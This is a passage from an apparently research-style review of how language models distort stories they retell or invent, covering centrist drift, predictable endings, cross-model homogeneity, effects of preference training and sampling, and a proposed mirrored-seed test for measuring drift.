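Alternatively, models may tend to mute whatever is strong in a source, whether or not the result is morally tidy. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center*, had nine models summarise news and found a systematic drift toward centrist framing, with Grok 4 the least affected. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) tested older models and found that between 14.5% and 34.5% of summaries changed the framing of interviews and product reviews, often by toning down praise in the reviews. Abdulhai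 and colleagues also had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness. Neutral essays were 69% more common among those who relied heavily on a model than among those who had no model, although people chose how heavily to rely on it. These findings all concern opinions, and models may treat events differently.

Muting would explain why the neutral observer's versions were lenient, but not why the bereaved family's were harsh. The simplest explanation for both is that the models write what they expect such a narrator to say. If so, the choice of narrator can determine whether blame grows or shrinks. A user who wants a faithful account is likely to ask for the neutral observer, whose distortions of accountability were the most lenient.

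## Stories that models invent or combine from several sources

A news article already specifies who acted and how things ended, but a model asked for a story about a rescue from a bridge has to invent the rescuer, the motive and the ending. Such a story has no source to distort, but it shows which events the model supplies when it isn't told what happened. Retellings can have gaps of this kind too. In the earlier example of learners with shared expectations, readers fell back on their prior whenever a text omitted what the driver did. A hundred invented rescue stories give a rough idea of a model's prior.

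Free stories don't show how often a retelling leaves a gap for the model to fill. Suppose that 95 of the 100 invented rescuers act at once. If a model drops the driver's hesitation from 20% of its loose retellings of the bus story, and fills the gap as it would in fiction, the driver will act at once in 19% of all its loose retellings. If it paraphrases the story clause by clause and drops nothing, the figure is zero, even though its expectations are the same. Free stories are therefore better evidence about loose retellings than about close paraphrases. This fits the results of Perez's team, who found a stronger pull when models only had to take inspiration from a text.

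There is some evidence that models fill gaps with story material. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026), a survey of 68 papers, cites a 2024 study by Sui and others in which made-up model outputs had significantly more narrative features than accurate ones. Liu and colleagues suspect that models fall back on narrative structure when they have no facts to rely on. They also report a test by Ahuja and others (2025) in which models introduced plot holes even when they had a source. The models' summaries of stories had over 50% more than the human-written originals, and the models' own stories had over 100% more.

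### Migrants on a hero's journey

Ghosal, Rubke and Pons (2026) found that ChatGPT and Gemini systematically defaulted to the hero's journey in stories about noncitizens. In this pattern, popularised by the mythologist Joseph Campbell, somebody leaves home, survives a series of trials and comes back changed. According to Liu and colleagues, the models' stories emphasised economic assimilation and positive feeling, and played down trauma, irregular immigration status and the experiences of non-white immigrants.

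This comes closer to the predicted drift toward heroism than anything in the retelling experiments. Whether a real migrant can stay in a country depends heavily on officials, employers, lawyers and luck, but in a plot made of trials and determination, the migrant gets most of the credit.

The match with the prediction is incomplete, though. Campbell's heroes usually have helpers and often refuse the adventure at first. A bus story that followed this pattern could keep both the passenger and the hesitation, but it would turn the hesitation into a fear that the driver overcomes.

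The subject may also explain part of the pattern. Stories about immigrants who work hard and prosper are familiar, and people given the same prompts might write them too. The survey doesn't report how often the pattern occurred or give a figure for human writers, so the finding is evidence of a tendency but not of its strength.

### Endings that a forecaster can guess

An ending can resolve only as much tension as the story has built up. *Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures that tension with a method called 100-Endings. The method stops a story after each sentence, from about 10% of the way through to 99%, and has a language model write 100 endings based on the text so far. A second model compares each ending with the rest of the real story and decides whether they share plot, events or actions, rather than just a vaguely similar theme. The score at each sentence is the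 fraction of endings that don't match.

One example is John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village". Richard walks Rebecca home through the snow, and she invites him up to see her tiny apartment. He thanks her for letting him see it. By then 91% of the text has been revealed, but 45 of the 100 forecasts are still wrong. In one of the wrong forecasts he pulls her to him, while in one that the second model accepted he reaches out but only touches the curtain.

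Sui and colleagues applied the method to fiction from the *New Yorker*, two collections of amateur stories, and stories by the ten top-ranked models on EQ-Bench, a creative-writing benchmark. On EQ-Bench, another language model scores each story against 22 criteria.

| Stories | Forecasts that miss, whole story | Forecasts that miss, last fifth | Share of each peak in tension that lasts | EQ-Bench score |
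|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New Yorker* | 76.5% | 60.7% | 52% | 79 |
| Tell Me a Story (amateur) | 69.3% | 31.1% | 39% | 61 |
| StoryStar (amateur) | 65.6% | 37.5% | 35% | 46 |
| Ten leading models | 63.0% | 21.5% | 23% | 81 to 84 |

The models' stories had the least tension by every measure in the table, although they had the highest benchmark scores. Whenever a story became harder to predict, Sui and colleagues checked how far the score fell over the next ten positions (fourth column). The *New Yorker* stories kept about half of each peak, while the models' stories kept less than a quarter. This quick loss of uncertainty helps to explain their low tension. By the last fifth of the models' stories, nearly four in five forecasts were right. Differences in length and genre did not account for the ranking. None of the benchmark's 22 criteria directly concerns tension, which may be why the models'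 stories still scored highest on it.

However, the forecaster is itself a language model, so it may predict other models' endings well because it would have written the same ones. The score would then partly measure how conventional a story is by models' standards. Sui and colleagues did ask five expert readers to rate the tension in six generated stories, and the average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the scores. With only six stories, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about one time in six.

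Better support comes from human readers in a 2025 experiment by Bissell and others, which Liu and colleagues describe. The readers ranked endings across 120 narratives, found the human-written endings more surprising, and preferred them. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) also concludes that human stories are less predictable than models' stories, and more cohesive. Its evidence includes 60 stories that people wrote for sequences of film images, and stories that five models wrote for the same sequences. The models did better on only one measure, how closely the characters matched those in the pictures. That exception matters for retelling because the images were a kind of source, and people strayed further from them.

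If one model can guess another's endings, the two probably share expectations about how a story should end, which could make retellings more alike. But a predictable ending isn't necessarily happy, and 100-Endings doesn't measure whether an ending brings relief, gratitude or a lesson.

Tian and others (2024) scored the words of model-written and human-written stories for pleasantness and arousal. The models' stories were positive and low in arousal throughout. Appel, Malecki and colleagues compared stories by ChatGPT with stories by 100 students and also found more positive emotion in ChatGPT's. In their second experiment, 380 people found the two kinds equally novel and entertaining, but ChatGPT's drew them less into the story world. Appel and colleagues attribute this to ChatGPT's lower use of personal pronouns. Models also removed personal pronouns when they revised students' essays.

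Together, these results suggest that models' stories end pleasantly but give readers little to be relieved about. In a bus story written this way, readers might learn in the second sentence that the teenager survives. The story would be more consoling than the source, but the rescue would bring less relief.

### Clear motives and closed arcs

*CASPER in the Machine* (2026) offers evidence on part of the prediction about moral tidiness. It uses eight traits from a theory of literary character to compare characters in human-written short stories with characters by popular models of eight sizes from four families. The models' characters were more often stylised (closer to a type), more often symbolic, and more likely to change during the story, for example from sad to joyful. The researchers suggest that the symbolism points to themes and lessons beneath the plot. The models also tended to "play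 it safe" and tie up loose ends.

Liu and colleagues report stereotypical portrayals, transparent motives and neatly completed arcs, regardless of the model's size. The pattern varied with the model's family and the story's genre.

None of these traits is quite the same as moral tidiness. A motive can be transparent and still mixed, as when readers can see that a bus driver wants to help but is also afraid. A thief who escapes and retires abroad has completed an arc without being punished. Inferring a lesson from symbolic characters is less reliable than checking whether the text states one. The comparison therefore supports the idea that models simplify characters, but it leaves open whether their stories reward good characters and punish bad ones.

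ChatGPT can write characters who are clearly innocent or guilty when asked. Ghosal (2026), in *Automating victimhood in rage baits*, had it write stories about migrants that were meant to provoke anger, in English and Bengali, using six prompt configurations. The stories established that a character was innocent or corrupt by piling up similar episodes with only weak causal links, which Ghosal calls overnarration. The episodes differed between the languages because ChatGPT encouraged readers to identify with victims of different economic and cultural conflicts in each language.

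A request for outrage practically requires somebody to blame, so this is poor evidence of what ChatGPT does by default. Still, such a story convinces readers of a character's guilt through repetition, without explaining what caused the harm. The noncitizens' stories followed a hero's journey, so the same subject can evidently become a story of striving or a story of victims and villains, depending on the request.

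These invented culprits are clear villains, whereas the models that retold news in Park and colleagues' study reduced perpetrators' responsibility more often than they increased it. Training that makes models careful about accusing real people could explain this difference, since a news report may concern a real suspect and an accusation in fiction harms nobody. That explanation is untested, but the difference is a good reason not to use the villains a model invents to predict how it will retell a reported crime.

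### Ten models and a typical story

If models have strong expectations about stories, different models should write similar ones. D K and Hatzel (2026) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, using 44 prompts from a Reddit forum where people write stories from ideas that others post. For each prompt, they took two stories by people and had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, write two each. Annotators then read a reference story and two others for the same prompt, and chose which of the two had a narrative more similar to the reference.

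When a model had written the reference story, annotators judged another model's story closer than a person's 91% of the time. Even when a person had written the reference story, annotators judged a model's story closer than another person's 73% of the time. The 73% figure comes from only 11 sets of stories, so D K and Hatzel also used software that compared the stories' themes, actions and outcomes. The software agreed with the annotators 82% of the time, slightly less often than the annotators agreed with each other (86%). Across 53,240 sets, it matched a human reference story with the other person's story only 31% of the time. It matched a model's story with a person's between 9% and 17% of the time, depending on the model.

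D K and Hatzel think that the largest models converge on an average narrative. This could make a model's story the closest match to a person's even if the model copied nobody. Treat each story as a point, and suppose that human and model stories scatter at random around the same centre. The average squared distance between two stories is then the sum of their average squared distances from the centre. If those distances are 4 for human stories and 1 for model stories (invented numbers), the result is 8 for two human stories, 5 for a human story and a model story, and 2 for two model stories. A person's story is then usually nearer to a model's than to another person's.

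The same explanation can also account for the smallest models if their stories have a different centre from human stories. When the comparison included only people and three versions of OLMo 3 7B, a judge model chose the other person's story exactly half the time. In the geometric example, this would happen if the squared distance between the models' centre and the human centre were about 3, since 5 + 3 = 8.

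Using stories from the forum may exaggerate the contrast. D K and Hatzel included only stories with at least 100 upvotes, and readers there may reward originality. Stories that ordinary people write for a colleague or a child might be less varied.

If models pulled retellings toward an average narrative, unusual stories would change the most. A story about a prompt rescuer and a grateful survivor is already close to that average, so it would change little. The bus story, with its unpunished mistake and silent teenager, could change more. But the experiment included no retellings, so it doesn't show that they change in this way.

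Asking models for variety helped little. D K and Hatzel had models take turns writing, showed each one all the earlier stories in its group, and told it to write something as different as possible. Each model's stories became less alike, but they remained much closer to other models' stories than to people's. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, clearly helped only the OLMo version that had not yet had preference training.

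Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, give a more detailed account of what models have in common. They gave 18 models 279 open-ended prompts of many kinds, not only requests for stories, and compared the answers on 25 measures. For each measure, they calculated

*N* = (*R* − *B*) / (*R* − *W*)

where *W* is the average distance between two answers by the same model to the same prompt, *B* is the distance between answers by different models to the same prompt, and *R* is the distance between answers picked at random from all prompts and models. If *N* is 1, two models' answers are as close as two answers by one model. If *N* is 0, they are as far apart as random answers. For overall meaning, *R* was 0.895, *B* was 0.176 and *W* was 0.101, so *N* was 0.719/0.794, or about 0.91.

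The models also expressed a similar mix of emotions (0.80). They overlapped much less in exact wording (0.34), and hardly at all in the stock phrases that ended their answers (0.10), which are not part of the plot. So two models could tell much the same rescue story in quite different words.

A high score for overall meaning can also hide differences in content. In ratings by people, it agreed less well with their sense of shared meaning (a correlation of 0.42) than a method that matched answers sentence by sentence (0.61). Between 2024 and 2026, the models in five families grew 10% closer in overall meaning, but 10% further apart by the sentence-level measure. Newer models may therefore share the gist of a story while disagreeing more about its details. This makes it risky to assume that a distortion found in one model will appear in the same form in another. (The 18 models were mostly small,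 and the largest commercial ones may behave differently.)

### Stories made from more than one source

A model can change a story by combining it with another, even if it invents no new events. Suppose a model combines the bus story with a second invented report, in which a retired swimmer dives into a river to save a child and later receives a letter of thanks. In the combined story, the driver dives in instead of using the rope, and receives the letter instead of silence. A search for unsupported events would find nothing, because both the dive and the letter come from a source. But the driver is now braver than in the bus story, and the ending includes gratitude that it lacked before.

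A model with no such preference would choose the rope about as often as the dive over many pairs of stories. There is little direct evidence on whether real models have such a preference. Perez, Léger and colleagues had agents combine two stories in the population experiment described earlier. They found that the stories grew more alike, but this doesn't show which story's characters or motives the agents kept.

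Beguš (2024) held the plot constant. As Liu and colleagues report, people wrote 250 stories and GPT models wrote 80 from identical prompts based on the myth of Pygmalion, the sculptor who falls in love with his own statue. Both people and models reproduced the myth's basic pattern. They differed most clearly in what they added, with GPT-4's stories showing significantly more progressive gender roles than people's. This change falls outside the three predictions, but it would matter to anyone who wanted a faithful retelling of an old story, because a character could acquire a modern attitude without contradicting the plot.

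Sui and colleagues built a program that combines the plot structure of a professionally written story with a subject from elsewhere. It breaks the story into steps, identifies what each step does and what it withholds from the reader, and combines this outline with the new idea in a detailed plan. A model then writes a story from the plan. The resulting stories closed about half of the gap in tension between models' ordinary stories and those in the *New Yorker*. A model can therefore avoid resolving a story early by following a source's structure when the instructions describe it explicitly, but a plain request to combine two stories doesn't include such instructions.

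*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* studies stories with several authors. Each story went through a chain of contributors who planned it, drafted it, and then reviewed and revised it twice. In some chains people did all the work, in others copies of GPT-4 Turbo (now an old model) did, and in the rest people did one kind of task and the model did the others. The researchers told every contributor to make the story as creative as possible. They ran about 24 chains of each type from four prompts and measured how much the final stories for each prompt differed from one another.

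| Human contribution | Average difference between final stories |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.53 |
| Both revisions | 0.40 |
| The plan | 0.36 |
| The draft | 0.28 |
| Both reviews | 0.21 |
| Nothing | 0.19 |

Readers rated the all-model stories as more creative than the all-human ones, at 5.10 against 4.35 on a seven-point scale, even though the all-model stories were much more like one another. In two chains from the same prompt, the model wrote about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter. People given that prompt wrote, for example, about an AI enjoying its first conscious experience and about scientists who fear that an AI will wake up.

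The model and the people also revised differently. Another language model labelled each change in the all-human and all-model chains. Of the model's changes, 44% were rewording and 10% added detail. Of the people's changes, 14% dropped story elements and 8% transformed them. In one revision, the model expanded a killing from a single clause into a scene with a secluded courtyard, masked conspirators and darkness. Such additions are reasonable in fiction, but in a retelling of a real murder they would be invented facts, even though the plot stayed the same.

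One of the human revisions is an example of both heroism and emotional payoff. In the draft, a character named Jackie apparently falls from a cliff so that other versions of her, in parallel universes, can grow stronger. The reviser removed this ending and had another character, James, catch her. The researchers chose the example to illustrate how people drop material, so it isn't evidence of how often people add a rescue, but it does show that a human editor can make the kind of change predicted for models.

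The chains in which people wrote the drafts come closest to retelling, because the model then revised a complete human text twice. During those revisions, the average difference between stories fell from about 0.35 to 0.28. This drop alone doesn't show that the model pulled human stories toward its own typical plot, because the difference fell more, by 0.11, when people revised other people's drafts. One of those drafts departed from the prompt and described a young man asleep on a bench, and the next person turned the scene into an AI's first experience of having a body. Some of the convergence in both kinds of chain may therefore have come from revisions that brought drafts back to the prompt.

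## How training, prompts and sampling produce the distortions

A model might favour quick rescuers and grateful survivors for at least four reasons. It may have learned this tendency from the stories that people chose to pass on. Preference training may have rewarded pleasant, clear text. The prompt may have encouraged the change, for example by asking for a vivid story. Sampling may have favoured wording that was already likely.

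### What each explanation predicts

A distortion inherited from the training text should be present before instruction tuning and preference training, and it should resemble the distortions in human stories. It won't necessarily favour happy endings, since popular legends contain far more danger and disgust than gratitude. A distortion caused by preference training should appear or grow during that training, and raters should prefer the distorted version to a faithful one. If the instruction is the cause, the distortion should shrink when the user asks for accuracy. A distortion caused by sampling should change with the temperature.

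These causes can also combine. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard idealised formula for preference training. A response's new probability is its old probability multiplied by exp(*β* × reward), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. The reward comes from a reward model, which predicts how highly raters would score the response, and *β* sets how strongly the reward affects the new probabilities.

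For a choice between two versions of a story, this means that preference training multiplies the odds of the better-rated one by a constant. If we treat the choice as a single step, a temperature of *T* then raises the odds to the power 1/*T*:

final odds = (original odds × e^(*βΔ*))^(1/*T*)

where *Δ* is the difference in reward. The instruction affects the original odds, because the model's probabilities depend on the prompt.

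Suppose that before preference training, a model drops the bus driver's hesitation from 10% of accurate retellings (odds of 1 to 9) and 50% of vivid ones, and that preference training triples the odds of dropping it. With these invented numbers, the hesitation disappears at the following rates:

| Instruction | Before preference training, *T* = 1 | After, *T* = 1 | After, *T* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
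| Retell accurately | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| Write a vivid story | 50% | 75% | 90% |

Lowering the temperature helps the accurate retelling, where the faithful version is still more likely, but makes the vivid story worse. At a temperature of 1, sampling adds random variation but no bias of its own. Real retellings involve hundreds of token choices, so the formula is only a guide to how the causes interact.

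### Tracing the lighthouse keepers

Hamilton and Mimno (2026) tried to trace one storytelling habit to the training data in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*. They sent each of five minimal requests, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times to each of Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 mini and a small OLMo model. They then had another model list the names, settings and professions in the 20,000 stories. They considered only the words that at least half of the models used, and selected the 11 most common with a statistical cut-off.

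At least one of those 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name "Elias" in 26.5%.

Hamilton and Mimno compared the frequency of these words with their frequency in published novels and in OLMo 3's training data, which is public. They trained a classifier to find the fiction in that data. Post-training here means all training after the initial training on a large body of text, including instruction tuning and preference training. The figures are occurrences per million words.

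| Word | Models' stories | Published novels | Pre-training fiction | Post-training fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| Lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Baker | 161 | 20 | 10.6 | 11.9 |

The names point fairly clearly to post-training. The evidence is weaker for "lighthouse", which is only about twice as common in post-training data as in novels, and "baker" is less common there than in novels.

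The share of stories containing the words also rose with each stage of post-training, from 3.0% of those used for instruction tuning (also called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) to 8.0% of those used for direct preference optimisation (DPO, which trains directly on pairs of better and worse responses) and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. Even so, fewer than 4% of the 78,958 post-training stories contained any of them. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that how common the words were can't alone explain the pattern, and that a small dataset may have had a disproportionate effect.

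The gap between 4% and 88% is partly due to different requests. Many of the post-training stories are fan fiction about cartoons, video games and Japanese media, where a lighthouse keeper would rarely fit. A fairer comparison would use only the post-training stories whose prompts left the subject open.

The tracing also doesn't prove that preference training caused the habit. Hamilton and Mimno counted only the accepted response in each pair, but DPO trains on the difference between the accepted and rejected responses. If the rejected stories mention Elias just as often, the pairs would not have trained the model to favour the name. Nobody retrained OLMo without these stories to see whether the habit disappeared, and the training data of the other three models is not public. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that models learn to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, and so produce the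 safest stories that remain. If so, a story pattern could become dominant without any rater preferring it.

### The same openings at four stages of training

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, compared four versions of one 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. These were the base model, which has had no post-training, and the versions after SFT, after DPO, and after a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Each version continued the same human-written stories from points between 40% and 90% of the way through. Software then labelled the main emotion of every sentence. For stories from the *New Yorker*, the shares were roughly as follows:

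| Continuation by | Conflict | Surprise or curiosity | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human author | 20% | 21% | 29% |
| The base model | 47% | 33% | 13% |
| The final model | 7.5% | 13% | 45% |

The base model's stories had more conflict than human ones, and post-training reduced it to well below the human level. This is consistent with the idea that models learn a tendency toward drama from human text and that later training suppresses it. Sadness and warmth stayed comparatively stable after SFT, so the later stages seem to have made the stories less dramatic without making them more consoling.

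The base model's figures call for some caution because its sentences averaged about 41 words, against 16 for the human authors, and a longer sentence has more room for conflict. Its prompt also contained only the story so far, while the other versions' prompts included instructions to continue it "to its conclusion" in the same style. The difference between the base model and the SFT version therefore combines the effects of training and prompting.

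The three later versions had identical instructions, so they are easier to compare. Between SFT and DPO, the variation in style from one story to another fell from 84% to 49% of the human level, and the final stage changed it little. This is good evidence that preference training makes stories more alike, but Li, Zhu and colleagues didn't measure blame or how the stories ended.

Endings differ between models and people. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024) found that 14.6% of human stories and 1.3% of GPT-4's followed a gradual fall. Gradual rises made up 4.4% of human stories and 13.0% of GPT-4's. The paper suggests preference training as one possible cause, but the comparison didn't include a base model.

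Other comparisons of base and trained models give mixed results on positive tone. Perez's team found that base and instruction-tuned models settled at nearly the same positivity in long chains. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how winning or losing money would feel. In a result they call preliminary, a base version of Llama 3.1 rated a £5 gain at about 41 out of 50 for happiness and a £5 loss at about 32 out of 50 for unhappiness. People given the same task rate gains and losses about equally, so this model leaned positive before any post-training and wasn't simply reproducing human ratings.

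*Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' survey answers with those of real respondents and found a clearer effect of post-training. Instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models gave kinder, safer or more socially approved answers than their base versions at four of five sizes. Across 18 models, the shift was largest for avoiding harm and for social approval, and close to zero for softening emotions. A preference for harmless answers could lead a model to soften blame in a retelling, but the survey questions did not involve retelling.

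*Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization* (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, 2026) reports that two methods of preference training, one of them DPO, produced emotionally flatter summaries than SFT alone. It attributes this to the penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier version during training. But in the usual set-up the earlier version is the SFT model, whose summaries were less flat, so the explanation is hard to reconcile with the result. The paper's figures for the same measure also differ widely between tables, which makes it weak evidence even for the direction of the change.

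### What raters and reward models favour

Preference training can reward emotional payoff only if people or a reward model score it highly. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that the responses people chose contained slightly more joy and love than those they rejected, but sentiment hardly helped predict the choice. A slight preference could still matter, because training multiplies the odds and can do so strongly if *β* is large.

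*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports an experiment in which developers explicitly rewarded warmth by training a chat model to earn "Love" reactions from its users. The model's responses became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks, while their length changed by no more than 2%.

Rewards used in training can also change a story's structure. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat*, Liu, Muston and colleagues (2026) had small models rewrite the endings of short stories after a change in the plot. They rewarded texts that contained more stages of a complete narrative, from an initial balance through a disruption to a new balance. In one story, the change was that a girl's flight to Paris crashes and kills everyone on board. Without this training, the model just reported the crash twice. After it, the model added that the wreckage lay at the bottom of the ocean, "a tragic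 reminder of the devastating crash". This ending is more complete, but it includes a reflection that nobody had asked for. When the task is to retell a story faithfully, the same tendency would add material that the source lacks.

Preference training may also strengthen patterns that a model learned from its original training text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues that raters tend to favour responses to which a base model assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. If most rescuers in human stories act at once, raters may prefer a version in which the bus driver does too, simply because it is more familiar. Training on their choices would then reinforce the pattern.

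Developers build reward models from existing language models, and reward models have inherited preferences from them. Christian and colleagues examined ten reward models built on Llama or Gemma. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement and freedom, while the Gemma-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about love and relationships. The difference appeared even when the preference data was identical, and Christian and colleagues traced it to the base models. A distortion that first appears during preference training may therefore come from earlier training.

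### How far instructions and sampling can change the result

The intended reader and the choice of narrator both had large effects in the retelling experiments, so the instruction clearly explains part of the distortion. But training seems to limit how much an instruction can change. Li, Wang and colleagues had three models answer survey questions as themselves, play a person with a given background, or predict that person's answer. The bias was largest when the models answered as themselves and smallest when they predicted, but it never changed direction. Even when the prompt described a malicious person, the models' answers on harm and social approval were no less benevolent than the average human's.

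*The Storyteller in the Model* (2026) describes a similar limit in role-play. Models played kind characters well but turned subtle villains into merely aggressive ones. The paper argues, without testing it, that such patterns come from the many stories about helping others in human text. Training models to be careful about harm would have much the same effect.

Sampling temperature affects how closely a model's style matches human writing. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), one version of GPT-3.5 came very close at a temperature of 1 but was among the worst models tested at 0. The benevolence bias, however, persisted when the temperature changed.

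An experiment on characters' names helps to separate the effects of sampling from those of the model's own probabilities. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) collected 44,782 stories from 20 models and measured the probability that two randomly chosen characters shared a name. When the prompt banned the most overused names, the models overused others instead, and the share of real names fell by more than half. The study then had the models write stories with blanks for the names and suggest five sets of names, each with a probability. Drawing at random from these sets made shared names 89% less likely. The models could therefore supply many other names, but mostly repeated the same ones when simply asked for a story.

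### Using chains to measure a model's expectations

The theorem about iterated learning suggests a way to measure a model's priors. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) applied it to GPT-4, which is now an old model. In one task, GPT-4 read a man's current age and predicted how long he would live. If it predicted 78, software picked a random age between 1 and 78 as the next man's current age. Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 of these chains, each 12 steps long, at a temperature of 1.

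This chain passed on only a clue, which the software generated by a known rule, so it came much closer to the theorem's assumptions than a retelling chain does.

The resulting priors resembled those of people in similar experiments, but they predicted GPT-4's separate judgements about causes only slightly better than a flat prior did. For causes that increase an effect, the correlation was 0.86, compared with 0.85 for the flat prior. For causes that prevent an effect, it was 0.79 compared with 0.72, but the average error was slightly larger.

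Guo and colleagues describe experiments in which Ren and colleagues used similar chains to study how biases grow, with models learning from earlier outputs placed in the prompt. Researchers could use the same approach to test whether a model is biased toward stories in which bus drivers hesitate. To find out whether that bias came from human stories or from preference training, they would also need to run the chains on the base model.

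### Training on model-written text

Distortions can also build up more slowly when people publish model-written text and developers train later models on it. OLMo's post-training stories may already be an example, since most of them come from data based on WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT.

Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, analysed this loop mathematically, using simple models that predict each word from the few before it. His drift theorem covers the simplest case, in which a model reproduces words at their current frequencies and nobody filters the output. If a form makes up a share *μ* of the text, its expected share in the next round is also *μ*. But the chance that it is absent from a new batch of *M* items is (1 − *μ*)^*M*, which is much larger for rare forms.

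The same arithmetic applies to a simplified collection of stories. Suppose 2% of rescuers hesitate, and a model writes 100 new rescue stories in which each rescuer has the same 2% chance of hesitating. The chance that none of them hesitates is 0.98^100, or about 13%. If 20% of rescuers hesitated, the chance would be about one in five billion. When the new stories completely replace the old ones, a form that disappears can't return.

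The average over many such collections stays at 2%, because some gain hesitant rescuers while others lose them. If the process continues, each collection eventually has only one kind of rescuer. Because the average is still 2%, hesitant rescuers must take over in 2% of the collections and disappear from the other 98%. Drift therefore usually removes whatever was rare, even though it isn't biased toward heroes. It is much slower if most of the old text remains. When new text replaces only a tenth of the collection in each round, the variance of the random change per round falls to a hundredth of what it would be with full replacement.

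Choosing what to publish changes the outcome. Riis found that if publication only reflects what is already common, the text loses any structure that a model with a short memory can't reproduce. Deeper structure can survive if publishers reward quality, correctness or novelty, but only if their standards demand that structure. A publisher who selected the most moving rescue stories might preserve elaborate plots while making hesitant drivers rarer than drift alone would.

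Guo and colleagues observed related effects in real language models that they retrained over ten generations. Less frequent variants disappeared first, at rates that closely followed a pattern known from human learners. Sentences expressed similar meanings more consistently at first and then less consistently, even when the initial texts were artificially regular. In that case, the consistency score rose from 0.52 to 0.54 and then fell to 0.33, so the early rise wasn't just the removal of irregularities from the initial texts.

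The quality filter that prevented this decline checked whether a passage could be used to answer questions, was consistent and survived summarising. A false story about a heroic driver could pass all these tests. Filtering for quality keeps the facts of an event accurate only if somebody compares the text with a record of what happened.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The versions of OLMo from each stage of training are public, so researchers could give them all the same seed texts and instructions. Two of the seeds could be the bus story and the same story with a driver who acts at once. The researchers would ask each version to retell both stories, once accurately and once vividly, at each of two temperatures. They would then count how often the hesitation disappears from the first story and how often one appears in the second. They would need many other pairs of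 stories to find out whether the result holds more generally.

If the base model's accurate retellings, sampled at a temperature of 1, drop the hesitation more often than they add it, the most likely cause is inheritance from the pretraining data. A bias that is absent through SFT and appears after DPO would point to preference training. One that appears at every training stage but only in the vivid versions would point to the instruction, and one that appears only at the lower temperature would point to sampling.

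The base model is the main difficulty because it needs examples to understand the task. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), changing the examples shifted base models' answers by 6 to 8 percentage points, about twice the shift for instruction-tuned models. The researchers should therefore use the same examples for every stage and repeat the experiment with several sets of examples.

Even a clear jump at the DPO stage wouldn't show which preferences caused it. To find out, the researchers could repeat DPO from the same SFT model with the raters' choice reversed wherever two stories differed mainly in how quickly a character acted. If the new model added hesitations instead of removing them, those choices would be the cause.

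## Predicting, measuring and reducing distortion in a given retelling

The size of a distortion depends on the model, the instruction and the text, so a user can't predict from published results how a particular model will retell the bus story, but can find out by running a small experiment with that model.

### A test with mirrored seed texts

The researcher should write down the predictions before seeing the results. Afterward, it is easy to explain a deleted engine check as making the story more heroic, or a punished one as making it tidier. Also, if someone tests 20 details at the usual 5% significance level, about one will seem to drift by chance even if none did.

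For each prediction, the researcher then writes a pair of mirrored seed texts, two versions of the story that differ in a single detail.

| One version | Its mirror image | Predicted drift |
|---|---|---|
| The driver hesitates | The driver acts at once | Toward acting at once |
| A passenger helps with the rope | The driver throws the rope alone | Toward the driver alone |
| The driver keeps the job | The bus company dismisses the driver | Toward dismissal |
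| The teenager never makes contact | The teenager sends a letter of thanks | Toward the letter |

The two versions of a detail should be about equally long and come at the same point in the story, so that length and position can't explain why a reteller cuts one and keeps the other. In the pair about the driver's job, the researcher should also count how often retellings omit the skipped check, since omitting it also tidies the story.

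The model then retells each seed text 100 times under a strict instruction ("Retell this report accurately at about the same length") and 100 times under a loose one ("Turn this report into a short story"). Every retelling needs a new conversation, so that the model can't see its earlier versions. Coders who don't know which seed a retelling came from record what it says about the driver's reaction. Here are some invented results for the loose instruction:

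| Seed text | Driver hesitates | Reaction not mentioned | Driver acts at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitated | 76 | 18 | 6 |
| Acted at once | 3 | 10 | 87 |

The hesitation is missing from 24 of 100 retellings of the first story, and 3 of 100 retellings of its mirror image add one. The net drift is 24 − 3 = 21 percentage points toward a prompt rescuer. Its standard error is √(0.24 × 0.76/100 + 0.03 × 0.97/100), or 4.6 points, so the true figure probably lies between 12 and 30. If the strict instruction gave 9 removals and 2 additions, the net drift would be 7 points with a standard error of 3.2, barely distinguishable from zero. Halving that standard error would take 400 retellings of each seed.

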